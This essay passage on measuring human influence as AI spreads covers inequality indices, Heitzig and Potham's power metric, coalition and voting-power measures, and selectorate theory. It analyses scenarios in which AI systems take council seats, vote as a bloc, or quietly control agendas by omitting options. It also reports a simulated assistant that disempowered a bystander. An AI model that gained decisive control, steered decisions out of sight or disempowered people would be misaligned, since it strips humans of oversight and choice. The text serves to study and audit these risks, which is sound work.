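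The choice of population also affects AI's reported share. Suppose a country's citizens hold 60% of control over its economy, foreign investors 30% and AI systems 10%. An index that includes only citizens and assigns the remainder to AI would put AI's share at 40%, four times the true figure. A national index therefore needs a separate line for foreigners. Similarly, *The Agentic Economy* (2026) gives a Herfindahl index of private AI investment in the three leading countries but does not present it as a measure of global concentration.

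## Combining total and spread in one measure

A designer has to combine the total and the spread into one figure to decide whether concentration or the even handover is worse for the country of 100 people. Economists face the same problem with income, because a country can have a high average income while most of its people are poor.

### Discounting the total for inequality

In *Real National Income* (1976), the economist Amartya Sen proposed multiplying average income by 1 minus the Gini coefficient. The result equals the full average if everyone earns the same, and is a tiny fraction of it if one person earns everything. It is also the average you would get by repeatedly picking two people at random and recording the lower of their two incomes.

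For influence, the formula becomes H × (1 − Gini), where H is total human influence. The country scores 0.90 at baseline and 0.45 after the even handover, the same as its totals, because everyone has equal influence in both cases and the Gini is 0. Concentration gives the highest total of the three, 0.95, but the lowest score, 0.95 × (1 − 0.897), or about 0.10.

Sen's formula fixes how heavily inequality counts, but Anthony Atkinson's earlier measure, from *On the Measurement of Inequality* (1970), leaves that choice open. His "equally distributed equivalent" is the amount per person that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual distribution. It is calculated by raising each person's share to the power 1 − ε, averaging the results, and raising that average to the power 1/(1 − ε). The parameter ε is called inequality aversion. At ε = 0, the result is the ordinary average. At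 ε = 1, the formula is undefined, and the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n shares) replaces it. As ε grows, the result approaches the share of the least powerful person.

The table shows Atkinson's figure multiplied by 100 people, so that readers can compare it with the total.

| | Baseline | Concentration | Even handover | Near-total handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total human influence (ε = 0) | 90% | 95% | 45% | 1% |
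| Atkinson, ε = 0.2 | 90% | 52% | 45% | 1% |
| Atkinson, ε = 0.5 | 90% | 18% | 45% | 1% |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 90% | 7.0% | 45% | 1% |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 90% | 5.5% | 45% | 1% |
| Sen | 90% | 9.8% | 45% | 1% |

Concentration ranks above the even handover if ε is below about 0.24, and below it if ε is higher. The designer's choice of ε therefore determines which outcome ranks lower, so she needs a way to tell whether that choice is reasonable.

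The economist Arthur Okun imagined carrying money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket and asked how much leakage we would accept. Suppose the bucket carries influence instead, and whatever leaks goes to AI systems that nobody directs. After concentration, each leader has 342 times as much influence as an ordinary person. With ε = 0.2, a small transfer from a leader to an ordinary person is worthwhile only if at least 31% of it arrives. With ε = 0.5, 5% is enough. With ε = 1, 0.3% is enough, so the designer would accept losing 99.7% of the transfer to AI.

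Few people who worry about a handover would accept that last trade-off, especially if influence lost to AI is hard to recover. A value of ε that seems moderate for income may therefore be too high for influence.

A combined score also doesn't show whether humans have lost control to machines or a small group has taken it from everyone else. Sen's formula gives concentration the same score as a handover to machines that leaves humans with 9.8% of control, spread evenly among them. A government that saw only the score would not know whether to break up a ruling group or to regain control of its machines.

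The score also doesn't remove the problem of hidden influence. Suppose again that an auditor finds only half of what the five leaders hold. If she credits the other half to AI, Atkinson's figure at ε = 1 falls only from 7.0% to 6.8%. If she credits it to ordinary people, the figure rises to 61%, and the country looks much healthier than it is.

### The United Nations' inequality-adjusted index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published an official statistic of this kind, the inequality-adjusted Human Development Index, since 2010. The ordinary index combines life expectancy, schooling and income. For the adjusted version, the UNDP discounts each of the three for inequality, using Atkinson's method with ε = 1, before combining them.

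Suppose half of a country's adults have 4 years of schooling and half have 16. The average is 10 years and the geometric mean is 8, so the discount for schooling is 20%. UNDP publishes the adjusted index next to the ordinary one, along with the percentage lost to inequality, and an influence index could be published the same way.

However, three features of UNDP's method would cause problems for a designer who copied them. The first is the geometric mean, which is zero if anyone has zero. UNDP's statisticians therefore add a year of schooling to everyone before calculating the discount, which reduces the discount from 20% to 16% in the example. Many people have no measurable influence over some decisions, so the designer would need a similar correction, and it could affect her result more than the data do.

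UNDP also trims the top 0.5% of incomes, because a few extreme values can distort a survey. In the loan market, the same trim would remove the owner of the AI fleet and leave 996 equally powerful loan officers, so the data would show perfect equality.

Finally, the discounts for health, schooling and income come from separate surveys, so the index does not show whether the same people do badly in all three. This overlap matters for influence because a group that dominates the economy and another that dominates politics can restrain each other, but nobody can restrain a group that dominates both. The index would be the same in either case.

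### Counting the goals a person can reach

Sen's and Atkinson's formulas use shares of control. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham start from the other meaning of influence, a person's ability to reach her goals. They proposed a measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and derived a revised version from explicit conditions in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They designed the measure for an AI system to increase, but we can also use it as a statistic.

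Earlier work on AI that increases people's power mostly used a measure called empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that a person's actions could carry into the future state of the world. If a person has eight buttons and each reliably produces a different result, her empowerment is 3 bits, since 2^3 = 8. If all eight produce the same result, it is zero.

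Empowerment doesn't take into account whether a person cares about the results of her actions. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) constructs a case in which empowerment is higher with a useless interface than with a useful one. A person has four possible goals and three turns. With the useless interface, she can flip one of seven switches each turn or leave them alone, but the switches don't affect her goals, and she can't reach any of them. With the useful interface, the switches are frozen, but she can reach whichever goal she likes. Her empowerment is 9 bits with the useless interface and 3.7 bits with the useful one.

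Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built that example to show what can happen. They also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations each, and ranked the situations once by empowerment and once by a quantity that rises with goal attainment. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Every outcome in these environments was somebody's possible goal, so there were no useless switches, which could make the agreement much worse.

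Heitzig and Potham count goals instead. They list goals a person might have, whether or not she has them. For each goal, they calculate her capability C, which is the probability that she would reach it if she tried, reduced for delay. C is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if it has become unreachable. Otherwise, it is the average C of the situations that might come next, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.9, a goal she would reach after two steps with probability 0.8 has a C of 0.9^2 × 0.8, or about 0.65.

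Her individual power, I, is then the base-2 logarithm of the sum of C^ζ over all her goals. The parameter ζ must be above 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who can choose any of k goals and be certain of achieving it has log2(k) bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of goals she can achieve. Squaring C gives less weight to unreliable options. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two different results, then each of the four results has a C of 0.5. The sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1, so she has 0 bits, whereas a choice between two certain results would give her 1 bit.

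The calculation uses a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option. With 5 options, she picks correctly 83% of the time and has 1.8 bits of power. Her power peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 options, because beyond that the extra errors outweigh the extra choice. Her empowerment in Klyubin's sense would keep growing with the menu. But with 19 options she gets what she wants only 53% of the time, which many people would not call more power than she had with 5.

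### From individual power to a figure for everyone

To combine everyone's power, Heitzig and Potham use the formula

P = −log2 (2^(−ξI_1) + 2^(−ξI_2) + … + 2^(−ξI_n)),

where I_1 to I_n are the individual powers in bits and ξ sets the inequality aversion.

They derive the formula from conditions they think a fair measure should meet. The measure should depend only on how much power people have, not on who has it. It should rise whenever someone gains power and nobody loses any. If a person has the same power in two situations, that person's power should not affect which situation ranks higher. Together with the disempowerment focus described below, these conditions mean that the measure must convert each person's bits into a score and add the scores.

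Another condition, delay invariance, requires the ranking of situations to stay the same if everyone's chances of reaching every goal shrink by the same factor. This shrinkage subtracts the same number of bits from everyone, and only three families of scores then keep the ranking unchanged: one in which each extra bit counts for more than the last, one in which all bits count equally, and one in which each extra bit counts for less.

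Heitzig and Potham's remaining conditions choose among these families:

- Inequality aversion: moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P, as long as the weaker one does not overtake the other.
- Limited trade-off: some losses to one person are so large that no gain to another, equally powerful person can make up for them.
- Disempowerment focus: adding an all-powerful person to the population leaves P unchanged.

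They say either of the first two conditions completes the derivation of the score, but the disempowerment focus alone seems to be enough. If an all-powerful person adds nothing, anyone's gains can contribute only up to a ceiling, and only the family with shrinking returns has one. A designer who accepts this condition along with the others must therefore also accept inequality aversion. The outer logarithm comes from a last condition, that a lone person with 3 bits at work and 2 bits in an unrelated part of life should have 5 bits in total.

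Suppose three people have 2 bits each, so each can choose among four goals. With ξ = 1, P is −log2(1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4), or about 0.42. Then one of them rises to 10 bits, or 1,024 goals, while the others fall to 1 bit, or two goals each. The total doubles from 6 bits to 12, but P falls to −log2(1/1,024 + 1/2 + 1/2), which is just below 0. Even if the most powerful person had infinite power, P would only rise to 0.

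This is closely related to Atkinson's method. P equals ξ times the logarithm of the equally distributed equivalent number of goals, minus the logarithm of the population, where the equivalent is calculated with ε = 1 + ξ. In the example, 1,024 goals for one person and two each for the others are worth about as much as three goals for everybody. Because ξ must be positive, ε is always above 1, which rules out the milder settings in the first table, including those at which concentration could outrank an even handover.

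A less strict measure is the sum of everyone's bits. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what a sum achieves. The researchers trained simulated assistants to help one person move around a small grid while a bystander pursued her own goals. In 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do, an assistant that maximised a version of the user's empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant did. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal.

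Yang and colleagues then had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the first assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also made the user considerably less successful. A plain sum still lets one person lose empowerment whenever another gains more. P would give extra weight to whichever of the two had less power, but Yang and colleagues did not test such a rule.

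### How well P protects the weakest person

Heitzig and Potham prove that, in a small enough group, no gain to the others can make up for one person losing her last bit, the difference between having two options and having none. If she and k other people start with 1 bit each, this holds when k is at most 2^ξ − 1.

Before the loss, the k + 1 people together contribute (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ) to the sum inside the logarithm. Afterwards, the person with 0 bits alone contributes 2^0 = 1. If k + 1 is at most 2^ξ, this is at least as much as the whole group contributed before, and the others still add a positive amount, however powerful they become, so the sum rises and P falls.

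Heitzig and Potham recommend ξ = 1 in their 2025 paper because it protects a person's "last binary choice". They connect this to the idea that benefits to others cannot override an individual's minimal rights. In the 2026 paper, they concede that their inequality aversion might seem extreme.

With ξ = 1, the guarantee of a minimal right holds between two people but weakens quickly as the group grows. With two others, taking someone's last bit raises P if each of them goes from two options to more than four. In a group of 100 people with two options each, the other 99 need only about 1% more options apiece, which makes the minimal right very weak.

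A higher ξ extends the guarantee to three other people at ξ = 2 and seven at ξ = 3. The designer would need a ξ of about 33 to protect each person against gains to everyone else on Earth. At that value, P depends almost entirely on the power of whoever has the least.

### Maximin and minimum thresholds

She could then judge each situation by its least powerful person. Philosophers associate this rule, called maximin, with John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that inequalities must benefit the worst-off. She could instead set a threshold, a minimum that everybody should have. Harry Frankfurt defended a view of this kind in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), arguing that what matters morally is whether people have enough, not whether they have the same amount.

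The table compares these rules for three people. (Only the order within a column matters, since the two versions of P use different scales.)

| Bits held by each person | Sum of bits | P with ξ = 1 | P with ξ = 3 | Least powerful person | People below 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 0.42 | 4.42 | 2 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 1 | 21 | 0.99 | 3.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, 1, 1 | 12 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1 | 2 |
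| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | −0.58 | 1.42 | 1 | 3 |

With ξ = 1, the second row ranks above the first, so two people's large gains make up for a third person losing half her options. Once ξ exceeds about 1.6, the first row ranks higher. The last three rows are equally good by maximin, so an analyst who used only maximin would see no change if the country went from the second row to the fourth, even though two of its three people would lose more than 99% of their options.

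Maximin is also sensitive to data errors, because the lowest measured value in a real population will often belong to someone whose data are wrong. A count of people below a threshold is less sensitive to such errors, and voters can understand it without mathematics. The auditor also doesn't need to know exactly how powerful the leaders are, only that they are above the threshold.

The result then depends on where the line is. In the country of 100 people, if the designer decides that everyone should have at least 0.5% of all control, nobody is below the line at baseline, 95 people are below it after concentration, and all 100 are below it after the even handover. If she lowers the line to 0.4%, nobody is below it after the even handover. A count also stays the same when someone already below the line loses the rest of her control.

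The designer can avoid the worst of this by combining P with a threshold. She could require that everyone keep certain powers, such as the ability to vote, change jobs and appeal against a decision, and use P to compare only the situations that meet this requirement. Heitzig and Potham suggest a similar-sounding rule for an AI system, which may help its user only as long as aggregate human power does not fall. But their floor applies to the aggregate, so it would allow one of the 100 people to lose her last bit if the other 99 gained slightly more options.

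### What P leaves out

The most serious gap for anyone studying gradual disempowerment is that P does not include the power of AI. In the town where AI businesses took over 80% of spending, P would rise by one bit (with ξ = 1) if residents' doubled budgets let them reach twice as many goals. Heitzig and Potham expect something like this from a system that pursues the objective they propose. It might do research and share the results, but gain more from them than people do because only the system can understand them. They consider it debatable whether this would be a problem if people also gained power.

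P also falls when the population grows, even if nobody becomes worse off. A hundred people with 2 bits each have a P of −4.64, and 200 have a P of −5.64. A designer comparing countries should therefore add the logarithm of the population, which turns P into a kind of average. However, the arrival of an all-powerful person would then raise P.

A more troubling version of the problem remains after that correction, because P can rise when someone dies or disappears from the register. If two people have 4 bits each and a third has 0, P is −0.17, and losing the third person raises it to 3. Heitzig and Potham's formal model keeps the population fixed, so the system they describe could not exploit this, and they acknowledge that difficult questions about population ethics will arise at large scale. A statistician who took the population from a new census every year would have to keep counting people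 who had gone missing to prevent their absence from raising P.

Another weakness is that the score depends on how the designer lists the goals. Suppose the designer enters 1,000 shades of wall paint as separate goals and an election between two parties as two. A tenant who may paint her flat but not vote would get about 10 bits, while a voter who could decide the election alone would get 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this kind of distortion and suggest deriving the goals mechanically from every possible state of the world, but then the result depends on how finely the designer divides the world into states.

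Power over other people enters the calculation only indirectly. Heitzig and Potham average each person's chances over all the goals that others might have. If a slave's master would block her in pursuit of one in ten of his possible goals, her chance of success falls by about a tenth, even if he never interferes. This partly captures Pettit's idea of domination. However, a mountain that blocked her path equally often would lower her score by the same amount, and P does not show that the master controls her. The focus on disempowerment makes this omission harder to accept, because an all-powerful person may be the greatest threat everyone else faces.

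There is also very little evidence about how the measure performs. Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small simulated grid with one robot and one human, who was stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way without knowing where the human wanted to go. With only one human, the test could not show how the measure handles differences between people. Heitzig and Potham promised a companion paper on estimating the measure at scale and testing it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues followed up the theory, but their simulations also contain one human at a time, and each lasts a single step.

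Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a check that a company could run on its own records. It compares how often users reach their goal with how often they would reach it by chance. If an assistant's users had 16 possible goals and succeeded 90% of the time, when chance alone would give about 6%, they would clearly still be steering outcomes. The company would have to know what each user was trying to do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against training a system on the result, because that would corrupt the measurement.

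### Power that people hold only together

Suppose 101 people vote on a law. Heitzig and Potham's method treats the other 100 as equally likely to vote either way, so each voter gets the result she wants about 54% of the time. If a ruler then abolishes the vote and decides alone, everyone else gets the result they want 50% of the time, by luck. If passing and blocking the law are the only goals that count, P (with ξ = 1) falls from −7.44 to −7.65 bits. In a country of a million voters, the same coup would lower P by only about 0.002 bits.

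If we give each of the 101 voters an equal share of the decision, Sen's figure falls from 1 to about 0.01. P hardly changes because it depends only on what each person can achieve alone, and a single vote achieves very little. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that a designer could also calculate the power of groups. Any 51 of these voters can pass the law together, whatever the other 50 do.

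## Counting who can decide: coalitions and voting power

If any 51 of 101 voters can pass a law, they hold a power together that none of them holds alone. Someone designing a measure of influence can account for this shared power by identifying which groups could settle a decision if their members agreed. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) build their measures of human influence on such groups in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*.

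### The RAND model

Boudreaux is the policy researcher who warned that AI would be hard to remove from institutions. Alvin Moon is a mathematician at the same American research institute, RAND. Their model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members' agreement is enough to settle a decision, and minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

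- **Distribution of decisive coalitions:** which groups can settle a decision, and who belongs to them.
- **Minimal coalition size:** how few members have to agree.
- **Composition of minimal coalitions:** how many of those members are human and how many are AI systems.

They also describe three ways in which AI can reduce people's part in decisions. Under human disenfranchisement, fewer people have a role in deciding, for example because an office automates its appeals panel. Under AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the groups that decide. Under AI agenda control, AI has no vote but shapes which options reach the people who vote. Boudreaux told RAND that he finds the last of these the most subtle, because people would not know about the options the AI left out.

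The same metrics can describe a court, a company board or a parliament. Using them doesn't require a common unit for dollars and court rulings, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give a vote on parking relative to a vote on policing.

### A nine-seat council

Suppose nine people sit on a town council that decides by majority, and nobody abstains. Any five members can pass a motion, so the council has 126 minimal coalitions, one for each way to choose five people from nine. Now compare two changes: a single executive with a staff of obedient AI systems replaces the council, or the council survives but AI systems that follow nobody's instructions take four of the seats.

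| | Nine people | One executive | Five people, four AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal coalitions | 126 | 1 | 126 |
| Members in each | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Minimal coalitions without any AI | 126 | 1 | 1 |
| Average human share of a minimal coalition | 100% | 100% | 56% |

Coalition size reveals the concentration of power in the executive, but composition does not, because the executive is human. When AIs take the four seats, coalition size stays at five, but only one minimal coalition is still fully human, the one that contains all five remaining people.

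Coalition size can miss milder forms of concentration, though. Suppose the nine people give their chair a veto, so that a motion needs the chair and any four others. Every minimal coalition still has five human members, but there are now only 70 such coalitions. The chair belongs to all of them, and each other member belongs to 35. An auditor would see this concentration only in how coalition memberships are distributed among the nine people.

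All three metrics also depend on the rule for attributing votes. If the four AIs vote as one of the five human members tells them to, she controls five votes and can pass anything by herself. The minimal coalition then has one member, and power is concentrated in her rather than partly handed over to the AIs. An auditor who counted each AI as an independent voter would wrongly report a partial handover.

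The number of all-human coalitions can also be a misleading measure of how fast people are losing influence. This table shows what happens as AIs that follow nobody's instructions take seats one at a time.

| Seats held by AIs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-human minimal coalitions | 126 | 56 | 21 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| All-AI minimal coalitions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average human share | 100% | 89% | 78% | 67% | 56% | 44% |

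The first AI removes 70 all-human coalitions and the fifth removes just one, but the fifth matters most because it gives the AIs, instead of the people, enough votes to pass whatever they all agree on. Moon and Boudreaux want their metrics to detect when the loss of human influence accelerates, and here the number of all-human coalitions falls most steeply when people still hold eight of the nine seats. A designer should therefore report whether any all-human coalition is left, as well as how many there are.

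Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. The effect depends on whether the minimum is a percentage or a number. The sole executive satisfies a rule that half of every decisive coalition must be human, since her coalition is 100% human. A rule that every decisive coalition must contain at least three people would exclude her. It would also exclude 45 of the 126 minimal coalitions on the council with four AIs, because those contain only one or two people. A minimum number therefore gives some protection against both the loss of human power to AIs and its concentration in a few people, provided that the three people do not all take orders from someone else.

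### How often one vote matters

Coalition counts describe the council as a whole, while the usual measure of a single member's voting power is the Penrose-Banzhaf index. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) describes the index as the share of all possible divisions of the votes in which a member is decisive, meaning that the result would have been different if she alone had voted the other way. The British scientist Lionel Penrose used the index in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf later reinvented it.

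For each member of the nine-seat council, the other eight can vote in 2^8, or 256, ways. Her vote changes the result only when the others split four to four, which happens in 70 of those ways, so her index is 70/256, or about 27%. The sole executive has an index of 1, because her vote always decides the result, and everyone else has an index of 0.

By the same arithmetic, each of the 101 voters on the law is decisive in about 8% of the ways the votes can split. The index falls as a group grows, even if its members remain equal, so an analyst cannot directly compare a council's values with a country's.

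To fix this, a designer can divide each member's index by the sum of all the members' indices. *Voting in the European Union* calls the result the normalised index. The designer can then use the normalised indices as the list of shares for calculating the total and the spread. On the council with four AIs, every member has the same index, so humans hold five-ninths (56%) of the voting power, and the effective number of human holders is five.

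This assumes that the AIs vote independently. If all four are copies of one model, they may always vote together, which would change the figures a great deal. They would then get their way unless all five people voted against them.

| | Nine people | One executive | Four separate AIs | Four AIs voting as a bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index of each person with a vote | 27% | 100% | 27% | 6% |
| Human share of all voting power | 100% | 100% | 56% | 25% |
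| Effective number of human holders | 9 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The bloc has 44% of the seats but 75% of the voting power. Each person has one vote in nine, but that vote changes the result in only 2 of the 32 ways the other votes can divide. An auditor should therefore check whether the AI members share a developer, a model or a set of instructions before counting them as separate members.

An analyst who has already recorded the minimal winning coalitions can calculate the index from them alone, using a method presented in *Power Indices and minimal winning Coalitions* (2008).

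The index measures something close to what the auditor tested in the loan market when she changed a lending rule and counted how many decisions followed it. According to *Influence in Weighted Committees* (2019), most voting power indices can be understood as measuring how sensitive the group's decision is, on average, to one member's behaviour. They differ in what they assume about the other members. The Penrose-Banzhaf index assumes that members' preferences are independent and that every pattern of yes and no votes is equally likely, which is rarely true of people who belong to parties or read the same news.

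### Whether the group can act

In 1971, the sociologist James Coleman proposed a measure for the whole group called the power of a collectivity to act, which is the probability that a randomly chosen coalition is large enough to win. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) describes this as the ease of reaching a decision.

Coleman's measure is one half for the nine people, for the sole executive and for the council with four AIs, whether or not the AIs vote as a bloc. Under majority rule with an odd number of votes, either a coalition or the members outside it have a majority, so exactly half of the 512 possible coalitions win. With a sole executive, the winning coalitions are the half that include her. The measure therefore does not detect either the concentration of power or the partial handover to AIs.

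This measure responds to changes in the rules. If the council required six votes instead of five, the figure would drop to 25%. This makes the measure useful for a case that the Penrose-Banzhaf index handles badly. Suppose all nine people keep their seats and the council adds an AI system that reviews motions. One rule might require both a majority and the AI's approval to pass a motion, while another might require only one of the two.

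| | AI must also approve | AI can approve alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI's Penrose-Banzhaf index | 50% | 50% |
| Each person's Penrose-Banzhaf index | 14% | 14% |
| Coleman's power to act | 25% | 75% |
| Smallest minimal coalition | Five people and the AI | The AI |

The Penrose-Banzhaf index is the same in both cases because it gives equal weight to the power to pass a motion and the power to block one. These powers pose very different risks in a handover. An AI that can only block motions may paralyse the council, but it cannot start a war or sell the town's water supply. An AI that can approve motions alone could do either if somebody proposed it. Coleman's figure distinguishes the two rules, and so do the minimal coalitions. With the veto, every minimal coalition includes the AI. Under the other rule, any five people can pass a motion without the AI, but they cannot stop the AI from passing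 one.

An auditor needs to count the coalitions that can block a decision as well as the all-human minimal coalitions. If she counted only those all-human coalitions, she would find 126 under the second rule and conclude that nothing had changed, even though every blocking coalition under that rule includes the AI.

### One coalition that decides everything

In the formal end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They regard this state as irreversible and suggest that analysts monitor how far a society is from it. Besides the difficulty of removing the machines, Boudreaux gives two reasons why people might not regain power: the AIs in control would have to agree to return it, and people might have lost the necessary skills.

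However, the formal condition can be met without AI being in control, and even when many people share control. The president who wanted to close the polling stations needed all ten of her commanders to obey. If she needed the same ten for every decision, her country would already have a single minimal coalition of eleven people, and any of the commanders could stop her. Replacing the commanders with machines would leave her as the coalition's only member. The number of minimal coalitions would still be one, although ten people would have lost their power to refuse. A council that can act only by unanimous vote also meets the condition. The distance to the end state is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst also reports the size and composition of the last coalition.

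The end state resembles the dictatorship in the best-known result of social choice theory, a theorem the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains that it concerns procedures for turning people's preferences into one collective ranking. Arrow's conditions require, roughly, that the procedure always gives a consistent ranking, that it respects unanimous preferences, that the group's choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two, and that nobody is a dictator. If there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no procedure meets all of these conditions, because any procedure that meets the first three makes one person decisive for everything.

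*Impossibility Theorems* (Endriss, 2011) sketches a proof of Arrow's theorem that uses only decisive coalitions. Arrow's conditions imply that if two coalitions are decisive, the people who belong to both also form a decisive coalition. They also imply that if we divide everyone into two groups, one of the groups is decisive.

For example, suppose nine people are split into a group of five and a group of four. One group must be decisive, say the five. The five are then split into three and two. Either the three are decisive or the other six people are. If the six are decisive, so is their overlap with the five, which is the two. Either way, one part of the five is decisive. Repeated splitting eventually leaves a single decisive person.

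Arrow's theorem limits what a voting rule can achieve. It does not predict that a society will drift towards dictatorship, with or without AI. Real councils avoid its conclusion by breaking one of the conditions. Majority voting on the nine-seat council breaks the rule about overlaps, because two coalitions of five may share only one member, who cannot decide anything alone. If we instead let the group leave some options unranked, the result can be an oligarchy, a single minimal coalition of several people who must all agree. The end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model covers both the dictator and the oligarchy.

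### Who sets the agenda

Majority rule avoids a dictator, but its results can be inconsistent, and whoever organises the votes can exploit this. Suppose the council must choose between a park, a school and a market for an empty site. Three members rank the options park, school, market; another three rank them school, market, park; and the last three rank them market, park, school. The park then beats the school, the school beats the market, and the market beats the park, each by six votes to three.

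The council votes on two options at a time, and an AI clerk decides the order. If the park faces the school first, the park wins and then loses to the market. If the school faces the market first, the school wins and then loses to the park. The option held back for the second vote wins, so the clerk can determine the result. If members anticipate this and vote tactically in the first round, the clerk can still get any of the three options by choosing a different order.

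The counts in the earlier tables have not changed. The council still has nine human members and 126 minimal coalitions, each person's Penrose-Banzhaf index is still 27%, and Coleman's figure is still one half. When researchers applied voting power indices to the European Union, the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis similarly objected that the indices ignore both what governments want and the European Commission's power to write the proposals that governments vote on.

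The clerk does not need a cycle if it can leave options out. It could offer only the park and the market, and the school would never reach a vote, even if all nine members preferred it.

A designer can include part of this in the count by treating the agenda as a stage of the decision. If only the AI can put an option on the list, the AI belongs to every minimal coalition for that option, like the AI reviewer with a veto. If any three members can also add an option, the AI no longer has that veto. The order of votes needs a separate safeguard, such as drawing lots.

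It is harder to find out what the AI omitted. For a random sample of decisions, the council could ask people who haven't seen the AI's list to write their own. If their lists often include a popular option that the AI left out, the human votes on the AI's options are weaker evidence of control than they seem. The comparison won't reveal options that nobody thinks of without AI, which may include some of the best ones.

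### Formal votes and real influence

*Voting in the European Union* stresses that the Penrose-Banzhaf index describes only potential voting power and ignores differences in how strictly parties discipline their members. Discipline can make a small group decisive without any change to the rules. Suppose five of the nine council members belong to one party, decide their position by majority vote among themselves, and then vote together. Any three of them can pass a motion through the full council. The other four members have no voting power, although the rules treat every seat equally.

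Advice can have a similar effect. Suppose the nine members all consult the same AI system. On each motion, each member independently has a 50% chance of following its recommendation, and otherwise she is equally likely to vote either way. Each member then votes with the AI 75% of the time, but the council does what the AI recommends about 95% of the time, because five or more members rarely vote against the recommendation at once. The AI has far more effect on the result than any member does, even though each member defers to it only half the time.

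That influence may still belong to a human. If the adviser faithfully reflects what its developer wants, the council has lost influence to the developer. An auditor could give different members different advisers for a trial period, or withhold the advice on some motions, and check how much the results change. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that evaluators of AI systems add tests for effects like these to their existing tests of capabilities and safety. Boudreaux says he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how a new model could affect human decision-making.

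Formal rules can also hide influence that people have. A constitution may authorise the president alone to command the police, so a lawyer who listed decisive coalitions from the text would find a coalition of one, the president, both before and after the machines arrived. This count would always have left out the ten commanders, who had influence because she needed them to carry out her orders.

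### Winning coalitions in real states

Comparing such dependence across countries requires a measure of how many people a ruler must keep on her side. Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow proposed one in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the main statement of selectorate theory. In their terms, the selectorate is everyone with a formal role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support she needs to stay in power. The winning coalition is about half of the voters in a simple two-party democracy, and may be a few officers in a military regime. A winning coalition resembles a minimal decisive coalition for the single question of whether the leader stays.

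The theory predicts that even a selfish leader will provide public services if this coalition is large enough. Suppose she has $1 billion, which could buy a clean water system worth $300 to each citizen. If she needs 1,000 supporters, she can give them $1 million each, and they would all prefer the money. If she needs 10 million supporters, she can give them only $100 each, so she keeps more of them happy by building the water system.

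The size of the selectorate also affects how much a ruler must pay supporters. Suppose a ruler needs 1,000 supporters and could recruit them from 10 million people. If a supporter helps a rival take power and the rival chooses a new coalition at random, she has a one in 10,000 chance of a place in it. This gives her a strong reason to stay loyal, so the ruler can pay her less.

If AI allowed a leader to survive with fewer supporters, the theory predicts that she would provide more private rewards and fewer public services, even if her character did not change. That fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument that states serve people partly because states need them. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues wrote about leaders who always need some human supporters, so their evidence does not cover what happens when the number approaches zero.

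Nobody can count a winning coalition directly in most countries, so Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues estimated its size from existing data on political institutions. A country gets one point for each of these conditions:

- The regime is neither military nor a mixture of military and civilian rule.
- The leader did not inherit the office or win it in a rigged, unopposed election.
- The process of choosing a leader is open to people outside a hereditary line.
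- Stable political groups regularly compete for national influence.

The measure is the sum divided by four, so it can take only five values, from 0 to 1. It roughly indicates the type of regime but does not count people. A score of 0.5 does not mean that the leader needs half of the selectorate, and two dictatorships with the same score may depend on very different numbers of people.

The measure also overlaps heavily with ordinary measures of democracy, which makes it hard to show that coalition size itself has any effect. Clarke and Stone argued in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) that the book had controlled for democracy in the wrong way, so the effects it credited to coalition size might come from other features of democracy. Many of the results did not hold once the method was corrected. In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow and his co-authors accepted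 the criticism of the method but not the conclusion. In new tests, they found the predicted effect of coalition size for 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. The reply strengthens the case that something in the index matters, but the index is still based on four facts about institutions rather than a count of supporters.

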